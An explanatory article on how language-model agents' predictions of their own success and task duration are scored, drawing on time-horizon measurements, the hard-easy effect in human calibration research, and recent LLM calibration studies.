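# Whether more capable language model agents are worse at predicting their own success and task duration

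## The question and how self-predictions are scored

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. The program that controls it is called a harness. Before starting a task, the agent can estimate how likely it is to succeed and how long the work will take. Anyone can check these self-predictions by running the agent and comparing them with the results. Agents now do far longer and harder work than they did two years ago. Whether they have also become better or worse at predicting their own performance depends partly on how the predictions are scored.

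Suppose a developer gives an agent a bug report for a Python library and asks it to predict, before it opens a file, the chance that its fix will pass the project's tests and how many minutes it will need. The agent answers 80% and 15 minutes. It works for six minutes and submits a patch that fails. Its time estimate was 2.5 times the actual time. The developer can conclude almost nothing about the 80% from this one failure, since something with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. Judging whether the agent's probabilities are accurate takes a batch of such predictions.

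A bad estimate does little harm on a six-minute job. Longer jobs take more money and displace more other work, so Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that an agent needs to predict its success before it begins and revise the prediction as it goes. In *AgentTime*, a benchmark of how well agents estimate and control their running time, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) put the cost of 666 runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about $12,000 at list prices, or $18 a run. They asked agents to work for periods ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. Barkan and colleagues also point out that an agent that can tell in advance what it will fail at is more useful to criminals, because a failed action in a cyberattack can give the attacker away.

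### Three moments of asking

An agent makes an in-advance estimate before it starts, a mid-task estimate while it is working, and an after-the-fact estimate once it has submitted its result. Barkan and colleagues gave each model up to 70 tool calls per task on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from open-source projects. After every call, they asked the model for its probability of eventual success, and they asked again after it had submitted its answer and reflected on it.

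The agent has quite different information at each of these moments. Before starting, it can use the task description and any knowledge of its own abilities. Partway through, it can also use error messages and half-working code. Afterwards, it judges finished work, which is closer to code review than to forecasting. Most older research on language models' confidence concerns this last kind of judgment, usually about answers to single questions, and good results there may not carry over to forecasts.

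It can be hard to get a model's estimate before it has solved the task. A reasoning model works in hidden text before it replies, and on a short coding exercise it can solve the whole problem there and then report its confidence in a finished solution. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the models' reasoning budget to zero for their single-step tasks, and they consider this a significant limitation. Tasks that need many tool calls largely avoid the difficulty, because a model cannot run the tests by reasoning alone.

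Questions about duration can come at the same three moments. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ask an agent how many minutes a task will take it, then start a separate run of the same task with no time limit and no requested duration. The clock time of that run is the agent's natural runtime and serves as the correct answer. They also ask how long finished runs took. A language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from information it is given, such as timestamps in a log. Its runtime also depends on how fast the provider's computers generate text, so a forecast in minutes is partly a guess about that speed.

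### Scoring predictions of success

Let $p_i$ be the probability of success that the agent states for task $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, over $N$ tasks. Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual one:

$$\text{overconfidence}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

A negative value indicates underconfidence. Because overconfidence is a difference of averages, errors in opposite directions cancel. An agent that predicted a 100% chance of success on five tasks it failed and a 0% chance on five it solved would have an overconfidence of zero.

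Expected calibration error removes most of that cancellation. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the tasks given 70%, 70% should succeed. To measure it, one sorts the predictions into groups of similar stated probability, takes the gap between average prediction and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps by group size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\bigr|$$

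Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, and $\bar p_b$ and $\bar y_b$ are the group's average prediction and success rate. The result depends somewhat on the boundaries between groups. A bigger weakness is that an agent can get a perfect score of zero without knowing anything about individual tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds on 40% of tasks overall scores zero if it predicts 40% every time.

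Discrimination is what such an agent lacks. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, and despite the name it has a simple meaning. Pick one success and one failure at random; the AUROC is the chance that the agent gave the success the higher probability, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{N_1N_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[p_i=p_j]\Bigr)$$

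$N_1$ and $N_0$ are the numbers of successes and failures. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so an agent could halve every probability it states without changing it.

The Brier score responds to calibration and discrimination together. It is the mean squared error of the predictions, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

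If the true chance of success on a task is $q$, the expected Brier score for stating $p$ is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. The first term is zero when $p=q$, so an agent does best by stating the chance it believes. The second term is the same whatever the agent states. It is largest when $q$ is one half and shrinks towards zero for tasks the agent is almost certain to complete or to fail, so Brier scores from different sets of tasks are hard to compare. A forecaster who says 50% for every task always scores 0.25.

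### Two models, four scores

Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks. Model A predicts a 70% chance of success on every task and succeeds on five. Model B has harder tasks and succeeds on three. It predicts a 90% chance of success on those three and 70% on the seven it fails.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 50% | 30% |
| Average predicted success rate | 70% | 76% |
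| Overconfidence | 20 points | 46 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.346 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

B scores worse than the other model on three of these measures but has a perfect AUROC. Its calibration error is larger than its overconfidence because overconfidence is a simple average, in which B's slight underestimates on the three tasks it solved offset some of its overestimates. Both models have a worse Brier score than they would get by predicting 50% for every task.

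Which model is preferable depends on how its estimates can be used. Suppose each task is a contract that pays a dollar for success and costs a dollar for failure, as in one of Barkan and colleagues' experiments. A model that acts on its own estimates should accept any contract it rates above 50%. A and B would both accept all ten, and A would break even while B lost four dollars. But an employer who had noticed that B gives 90% to the tasks it will complete and 70% to those it will fail could take only the 90% contracts and earn three dollars. A's estimates can't be used to choose among tasks because they are all the same. The best correction for A is to read its 70% as 50%, which lowers its Brier score to 0.25. Reading B's 90% as 100% and its 70% as 0% would lower its score to zero.

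So a claim that a more capable model is "worse" at predicting its success needs to name a measure and account for the tasks. B's tasks were harder, and harder tasks tend to raise overconfidence by themselves, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A third quantity, responsiveness, helps with that problem. It is how much stated confidence changes when the true chance of success changes, where 1 means confidence changes by the same amount and 0 means it doesn't change at all.

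### Scoring predictions of time

For time the natural unit of error is a ratio. Missing by ten minutes is trivial on a day-long job and absurd on a one-minute job. Write $\hat T_i$ for the forecast and $T_i$ for the natural runtime; then $\hat T_i/T_i$ is 2 when the agent expects to take twice as long as it does and 0.5 when it expects to take half as long. The geometric mean of these ratios shows any consistent lean towards forecasts that are too long or too short. To measure the size of the misses regardless of direction, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko turn each ratio so that it is at least 1 and take the geometric mean of the results. This is the typical deviation:

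$$\text{typical deviation}=\exp\!\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_i\Bigl|\ln\frac{\hat T_i}{T_i}\Bigr|\Bigr)$$

A value of 1 is perfect, and a value of 3 means that forecasts are typically too high or too low by a factor of three.

They also fit a straight line to the logarithms:

$$\log \hat T_i=\alpha+\beta\log T_i+\varepsilon_i$$

The slope $\beta$ is the compression exponent. When it is 1, forecasts grow in proportion to the actual runtime. When it is 0, forecasts do not rise with runtime, as with an agent that always gives the same guess. When it is 0.5, a task that takes 100 times longer gets a forecast only 10 times longer.

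No single one of these numbers is enough to describe an agent's forecasts. Suppose three tasks take 2, 10 and 50 minutes. An agent that forecasts 4, 20 and 100 minutes has a typical deviation of 2 and a compression exponent of 1, and its user can correct each forecast by halving it. An agent that forecasts 10 minutes for all three has no overall bias, since its ratios of forecast to actual time (5, 1 and 0.2) have a geometric mean of exactly 1. But its typical deviation is about 2.9 and its exponent is 0, so the user can't tell from its forecasts which task is the long one.

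Real runtimes are noisier than this. The same agent may take eight minutes on one attempt and fifteen on the next, so even an ideal forecast will miss. Random variation in the measured runtimes also pulls the fitted slope towards 0. Single runs are therefore grounds for some caution, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mostly did not repeat their runs.

### Time horizons

"More capable" needs a yardstick too. A common one for agents is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measurement at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They assembled 170 tasks that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours, among them picking out a shell script from four file names (three seconds) and speeding up a trading simulator with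 custom graphics-chip code (eight hours). They timed skilled professionals on most of them, estimated the rest, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent they then fitted a curve:

$$p_{\text{success}}=\sigma\bigl(\beta_{\text{agent}}(\log h_{\text{agent}}-\log t_{\text{task}})\bigr)$$

Here $t_{\text{task}}$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. $\beta_{\text{agent}}$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and is unrelated to the compression exponent. The formula gives 50% when $t_{\text{task}}$ equals $h_{\text{agent}}$, so $h_{\text{agent}}$ is the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that models' time horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%.

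The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, though the speedup varies with the agent's setup and the company serving the model. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes. A longer horizon also doesn't imply that an agent can predict how long it will take to finish a task.

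An agent's time horizon is also only a rough guide to whether it will succeed at a particular task. METR describes an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, attempting tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew only how long the tasks take people would predict a success rate near 50% for each. An agent that knew its own abilities could do much better by separating the tasks it always solves from those it never does, though chance would still decide many of the mixed cases.

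Horizons have been growing quickly, and their growth has recently sped up. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), and METR (2026) put the long-run figure at 196 days after enlarging its set of tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, nearly twice the long-run rate. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

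The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller increase in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

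Horizons also grow roughly tenfold in a year at the November rate. A fixed set of tasks will therefore become easy for successive models, while success rates may stay flat or fall if researchers keep replacing the tasks with harder ones. Either choice can change measured overconfidence even if the models' self-knowledge has not changed.

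## How task difficulty produces overconfidence

People tend to be overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have studied it for decades, mostly with quizzes.

### The effect in people

The best-known experiments are in Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff's 1977 paper *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?* Volunteers chose between two answers and then gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they had chosen correctly. In one experiment, they judged whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was 68%, according to Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* (1993). In another, they read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were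 right 47% of the time and were 65% confident.

Confidence rose on easier tests, but by less than accuracy did. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reports that across 16 experiments of this kind, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Confidence and accuracy matched best when people got about 80% of the answers right. Above that, people were often underconfident.

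Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1977 that intelligence and expertise made little difference to calibration once questions were equally difficult. They compared graduate students with their usual volunteers, mostly undergraduates, on two sets of 73 items chosen so that both groups got the same share right. The graduate students were only slightly better calibrated. In another test, psychology graduate students got 76% right on both psychology and general knowledge questions, and they were no better calibrated in their own field.

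### Over- and underconfidence from the same noise

Random error in people's judgments can produce both overconfidence and underconfidence. Some researchers had started with events of known probability, looked at what people said about them, and found underconfidence. Others had started with statements people made with a given confidence, checked how often they were right, and found overconfidence. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They then reproduced the pattern with a model in which random error disturbs people's true judgments.

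Suppose a forecaster faces equal numbers of tasks with true chances of success of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The forecaster senses each chance correctly but states a number that is 20 points too high or too low at random, within the limits of 0% and 100%. Tasks that are certain to succeed then get an average forecast of 90%, which looks like underconfidence. But the tasks with a forecast of 100% are an even mix of certain successes and tasks with an 80% chance, so only 90% of them succeed, which looks like overconfidence. Across all the tasks, the average forecast equals the average success rate.

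### A linear model

The hard-easy effect needs only one assumption, that confidence moves less than the true chance of success does. Let $p$ now stand for the true chance of success and $c$ for the average confidence an agent states on tasks with that chance. Suppose the relation is a straight line:

$$c=a+b\,p$$

The slope $b$ is responsiveness. Subtracting $p$ from both sides gives overconfidence:

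$$c-p=a-(1-b)\,p$$

If $b$ is below 1, overconfidence falls as tasks get easier. It reaches zero at $p=a/(1-b)$ and is negative above that. With $a=0.5$ and $b=0.4$, for example, overconfidence is +32 points on tasks with a 30% chance of success, +14 points at 60% and −4 points at 90%, and it crosses zero at about 83%.

These values give results close to human behavior. They imply average confidence of 67% when accuracy is 43%, and 87% when accuracy is 92%, near the two ends of the range that Lichtenstein and colleagues found. People in those experiments could not report confidence below 50%, because they had already picked the likelier of two answers. An agent forecasting its own success can say 5%, so it has more room to lower its confidence on hard tasks.

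A low $b$ doesn't have to come from bad reasoning. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, consider someone who has just taken a quiz and has only a rough impression of how it went. A sensible estimate of the score is a weighted average of the score the person expected beforehand, $m$, and that impression, $y$:

$$\text{estimate}=\alpha\,m+(1-\alpha)\,y$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and should be larger when the impression is less reliable. If impressions are correct on average, the average estimate is $\alpha m+(1-\alpha)p$, which is the linear model with $a=\alpha m$ and $b=1-\alpha$. The point of zero overconfidence is then $m$. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $m$ is 83%, so the person expected to get 83% right and gives that expectation more weight than the impression. On average, they estimate their score correctly on a quiz as hard as they expected,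 overestimate it on a harder one, and underestimate it on an easier one.

Moore and Healy point out that people who overestimate their own scores on hard tests also tend to believe they did worse than others. This fits their account, in which people know even less about others' scores than about their own and so overestimate others' scores by more. Vanity would be a difficult explanation to defend, since these people rank themselves below others. Moore and Healy describe a similar reversal for time, where people tend to overestimate how long short tasks will take.

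### One change in capability, three results

Now suppose a developer replaces a model with a more capable one. Both have $a=0.5$ and $b=0.4$, so they translate their chance of success into stated confidence in exactly the same way. The old model succeeded on 60% of its tasks. The new model's overconfidence depends on which tasks the developer gives it:

| Model and tasks | Success rate | Average prediction | Overconfidence |
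|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, original tasks | 60% | 74% | +14 points |
| New model, original tasks | 90% | 86% | −4 points |
| New model, tasks hardened to keep the success rate the same | 60% | 74% | +14 points |
| New model, tasks hardened faster than capability grew | 30% | 62% | +32 points |

On the original tasks, the new model no longer appears overconfident. If the developer makes the tasks harder at the same pace as the model improves, overconfidence stays the same. If the tasks get harder faster than that, overconfidence more than doubles. A developer who saw only the first and last rows might conclude that greater capability had reduced the model's self-knowledge, even though $a$ and $b$ are the same in every row.

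Measuring overconfidence at a single level of difficulty can also miss a real fall in responsiveness, $b$. Suppose the new model's $b$ fell to 0.2 while $a$ rose to 0.62. On tasks with a 60% chance of success, it would still predict 74%, so its overconfidence would still be 14 points. But it would be overconfident by 38 points on tasks with a 30% chance and underconfident by 10 points on tasks with a 90% chance. Detecting a fall in $b$ therefore takes at least two levels of difficulty. If only $a$ rose, overconfidence would grow by the same amount at every level. Calibration would be worse, but the model would distinguish hard tasks from easy ones as well as before, and a user could subtract the excess.

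A model's self-knowledge can also get worse without any change in $a$ or $b$, which describe averages. Its predictions could become noisier from task to task while the averages stay the same, and discrimination, measured by AUROC, would then fall. But AUROC also depends on the tasks. A forecaster that always predicts the exact chance of success has an AUROC of 0.90 if half the tasks have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. Its AUROC is only 0.60 if those chances are 60% and 40%, because the outcomes are harder to predict. So a drop in AUROC between two benchmarks is evidence of worse self-knowledge only if the true chances of success are about as spread out in both.

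### How much of the effect is an artefact

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much of the hard-easy effect is an artifact of how it is measured. One problem is sorting questions by their results, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did in their early work when they called a question hard if many people had got it wrong. In one of those analyses, the least knowledgeable students got only 34% of the hardest items right, with an average confidence of 68%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the sorting had evidently collected questions on which these students were misled or unlucky, and any confidence looks excessive on such questions. To check their results, the researchers gave hard and easy questions as separate tests to new groups of 48 and 45 people, and found essentially the same calibration.

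Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, then fixed difficulty before anyone answered. They used 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people, or whether Rome or Tokyo is farther from Melbourne. Each involved two numbers, and they classed a question as hard if the numbers were close together. The division worked, with people getting 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones. For each person they then calculated how far average confidence moved relative to accuracy:

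$$b=\frac{\bar c_{\text{easy}}-\bar c_{\text{hard}}}{\bar y_{\text{easy}}-\bar y_{\text{hard}}}$$

This is $b$ in the linear model, where $\bar c$ is average confidence and $\bar y$ is the share of correct answers. They compared 12 untrained people, 15 people they had previously trained with feedback on their calibration, and eight "experts", including themselves, who had studied how people judge probabilities.

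| Group | Correct answers | Overconfidence | Responsiveness | Accuracy at which overconfidence would be zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | +6 points | 0.37 | 78% |
| Trained | 67% | −3 points | 0.30 | 63% |
| Experts | 75% | −7 points | 0.60 | 58% |

The effect persisted when the researchers set difficulty in advance. Everyone's responsiveness was below 1, even that of people who knew all about the problem. The trained group had the best calibration score, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that it may have been lucky to get a test of about the right difficulty. It was less confident overall than the untrained group and no more responsive. The experts were the most responsive, but they had overcorrected and become underconfident, so their calibration score was no better than the untrained group's.

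The sharpest criticism came from Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. One of their objections was that quiz writers like surprising facts, which people tend to get wrong when they guess sensibly. Lichtenstein and colleagues had themselves warned about such questions, for example whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results from ordinary quizzes with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% in both, but accuracy was 64% on the ordinary quizzes (9 points of overconfidence) and 72% on the random questions (1 point).

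In 1992, Griffin and Tversky argued that earlier results of this kind arose because the randomly drawn questions were easier. They had found overconfidence on questions comparing randomly chosen US states, where accuracy was as low as 49%. To address this objection, Juslin and colleagues compared hard quizzes with equally hard random samples of questions. People got 65% right on both. They were still overconfident by 5 points on the random samples, but by 10 points on the quizzes, so difficulty can't explain the whole difference between the two kinds of test.

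Their other objections are statistical. At the ends of the probability scale, errors can go only one way, as with the noisy forecaster. Luck also affects both the score and the overconfidence calculated from it. Suppose four people each have a true accuracy of 75% and state 75% confidence, but by chance two score 80% and two score 70%. The high scorers appear underconfident by 5 points and the low scorers overconfident by 5. Plotting overconfidence against score gives a perfect hard-easy effect, although all four are equally able and perfectly calibrated.

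Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own data sets for both problems. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy, which corresponds to $b=0.37$. Afterwards it fell by only 0.20 points, or $b=0.80$, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval allows a $b$ from 0.53 to just above 1, so the data are compatible with anything from about half responsiveness to full responsiveness. They urge caution because each correction relies on assumptions, and errors in those assumptions could add up.

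Merkle (2009) proved the statistical point in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*. The effect appears whenever confidence rises by less than one point, on average, for each one-point rise in the measured success rate. Perfectly calibrated judges will almost always meet that condition if they take several tests of similar difficulty, because luck changes their scores but not their confidence. People who answer at random also meet it. Merkle concludes that the effect alone can't distinguish good judges from bad ones.

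Its size can still be informative if the tests really differ in difficulty and contain enough tasks. If each task has an even chance of success, luck alone gives the success rate a standard deviation of about 7 points on 50 tasks and less than 2 points on 1,000. The 1980 study found a 24-point gap in accuracy between easy and hard questions, which is too large for this kind of luck to explain.

Other researchers argued that overconfidence is real. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) answered both the psychological and the methodological criticisms in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, and *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) directly criticised Erev and colleagues. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an artefact. If luck in the scores makes forecasts look overconfident, people who rely on the forecasts are no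 worse off. Noise in the forecasts themselves, however, can harm them. An employer who accepts a contract because an agent gave a 90% chance of success loses the same money if the agent fails, whether the agent has a biased view of itself or reports an accurate view badly.

### Unskilled and overconfident

There is a similar dispute over Kruger and Dunning's 1999 finding that the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. Krueger and Mueller argued in 2002 that regression to the mean accounts for much of this pattern. Grouping people by test score puts unlucky test-takers in the bottom group, and people with an imprecise idea of their own ability tend to guess too high when it is low.

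In a later study, *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning tested experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident, but according to a summary by the John Templeton Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, this was because they got more answers right. They were at least as confident as non-experts in their wrong answers, and little better at telling which of their answers were more likely to be right. The linear model also predicts that a stronger language model will be less overconfident if the tasks stay the same.

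### Designs that avoid the artefact

The most important precaution is to set difficulty without looking at the answers that will later be scored. For agents, one could group tasks by how long they take skilled people, though human time doesn't always reflect how hard a task is for AI. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates difficulty from life tables, in a test called LifeEval. The worst choice is to sort an agent's tasks into those it solved and those it failed, because every forecast above 0% on a failed task would then count as overconfidence, even from a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

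If no independent measure of difficulty exists, researchers can split the data. Juslin and colleagues, using a method from Klayman and co-workers, measured accuracy on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other, so that the same luck couldn't affect both. With agents, researchers could run each task many times, estimate its difficulty from half of the runs, and compare the predictions with the results of the other half.

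The choice of tasks matters as much for agents as it did for quizzes. If the builders of a benchmark keep only tasks that current models fail, they select for tasks that are harder than they look, much as a quiz writer does. Models tested on it may then look more overconfident than they would on a random sample of real work, even if that sample were equally hard. To compare an old model with a new one fairly, researchers would need to draw both sets of tasks the same way and estimate $a$ and $b$ for each model over a range of difficulties.

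The range of task difficulty should leave out tasks the agent almost never completes. When the true chance of success is close to zero, a forecast has almost no room to be too low, so even small random errors produce overconfidence on average.

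## The hard-easy effect in language models

Language models show the hard-easy effect too. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident in their preferred answers and got 79% right. They were mostly underconfident on the easy sets, which covered science trivia and SAT reading passages. But most were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

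Results like these are weak evidence of which models judge their own accuracy better. OpenAI's o3 got 97% of the logic puzzles right and was 82% confident, while the older GPT-4o got 36% right and was 86% confident. But o3 may state modest confidence about everything. On the reading passages, it got 98% right and was 76% confident. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports a similar contrast among six models answering multiple-choice questions in 37 programming languages. The weaker models were overconfident, and the stronger ones were better calibrated or even underconfident. But models of differing ability would produce the same pattern even if they all adjusted their confidence to difficulty by the same amount.

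In five of the six sets, the models wrote some reasoning, gave an answer and then stated their confidence, all in one reply, so these are after-the-fact estimates. In the sixth set, the models judged answers that the researchers had supplied.

### Setting difficulty with life tables

The ordinary question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. LifeEval, which Michael and colleagues designed for the study, varies the difficulty of a single kind of question. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

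The researchers then calculate the true probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For a guess $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, about a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, it is

$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

Here $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that a person aged $a$ lives to age $i$. If the model guesses 78 with a margin of one year, the sum adds the chances of dying at 77, 78 and 79.

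A question's difficulty is 1 minus the highest probability of being right that any guess could achieve, so it doesn't depend on the models' answers. Luck can't affect the scores, because each is a calculated probability rather than a single right or wrong result. This removes one of the statistical artefacts that complicate research on people.

The hard-easy effect was still large. With a one-year margin, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a 20-year margin, they were 80.5% confident and had a 92.0% chance. A straight line through these two points has a slope of 0.56, the models' average responsiveness. On that line, overconfidence reaches zero at a success rate of about 66%. Some of the overconfidence at the hardest level may come from the limits of the scale.

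### Reasoning models and chat models

Michael and colleagues also measured how fast each model's overconfidence rises with difficulty. If a model's guesses are close to the best possible, difficulty is roughly $1-p$. Writing $h$ for the regression coefficient and $k_0$ for the intercept gives

$$c-p=k_0+h(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad c=(k_0+h)+(1-h)\,p$$

Responsiveness is therefore about $1-h$. The coefficient $h$ averaged 0.168 for five models that the researchers classed as reasoning models and 0.732 for six they classed as chat models, which implies responsiveness of about 0.83 and 0.27, respectively.

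| Model | Group | True probability | Confidence | Coefficient | Implied responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.092 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 | 0.82 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.189 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.327 | 0.67 |
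| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.192 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.782 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.874 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.941 | 0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 | 0.00 |

The two groups guessed ages almost equally well. Their guesses had an average chance of 54.2% and 52.8% of being right, when the best possible guesses would have had 56.8%. But the reasoning models' stated confidence tracked the true probability of being right more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Claude Haiku 3's average confidence was about 80% and hardly changed with difficulty.

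Reasoning models are generally the more capable group, so this is evidence against the idea that more capable models are worse at judging their own performance. But responsiveness doesn't rise with every improvement in capability, since Claude Sonnet 4 was less responsive than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7. The grouping is also questionable. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model, but it got 97% of the logic puzzles right, as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the two Claude Sonnet models got only 42% and 45%. Moving Flash to the reasoning group would widen the gap, because the remaining chat models' coefficients average 0.84.

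Some models may have learned the life tables in training. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for signs of this in the models' written reasoning. It found that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used specific table values in 71% to 72% of their responses, and o3 did so in half. Among responses with no sign of exposure, the average coefficients were much the same as before, at 0.197 and 0.728. This check is weak for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which had only 116 such responses between them. The two Claude Sonnet models provide better evidence because they almost never used specific table values. Their coefficients were 0.177 and 0.264 on their 1,175 responses with no sign of exposure, still far below GPT-4o's 0.598.

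A more basic limitation is that LifeEval requires little self-knowledge. The uncertainty is mostly about human lifespans, and a model can estimate it from population statistics. An agent forecasting whether it will fix a bug has to judge its own abilities, which it can't look up in a published table.

### The same models on standard and hard tasks

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested 12 models on a wider range of questions. Their 38 tasks ranged from spotting anachronisms to competitive programming. The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection of language model tests, and the hard ones came from newer benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam. The models answered each question and then rated their confidence from 1 to 10 in the same reply.

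All 12 models were more overconfident on the hard tasks, by 12 to 40 points. The table shows the six main models and two of the smallest.

| Model | Overconfidence, standard tasks | Overconfidence, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −2.5 points | 19.6 points |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2 points | 34.0 points |
| GPT 5.2 mini | 10.8 points | 37.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.7 points | 33.1 points |
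| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | 16.5 points | 33.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.2 points | 49.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.0 points | 53.4 points |
| Qwen 3 4B (instruct) | 40.8 points | 62.9 points |

The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as probabilities. A rating of 7 out of 10 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance, so the size of each gap is approximate. The increase from standard to hard tasks is more convincing because it appears in every model.

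Larger models were less overconfident on the standard tasks, as one would expect if those tasks were easier for them. Comparing models with similar success rates is more informative. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues required models to answer every question in a set of nine hard tasks, Claude got 28% right and Llama 3.3 70B got 27%. Across all the hard tasks, Claude was overconfident by 20 points and Llama by 49, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

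The researchers also asked for other ratings, including how much effort the model had spent and how able it was to do the task. On the hard tasks, the best of these ratings averaged an AUROC 7 to 9 points higher than confidence. Choosing the best rating after seeing the results somewhat overstates its advantage, but effort was most often the best. Larger models also reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the effort ratings reflect the model as well as the question. A model can evidently provide information about its likely failures that is missing from its stated confidence.

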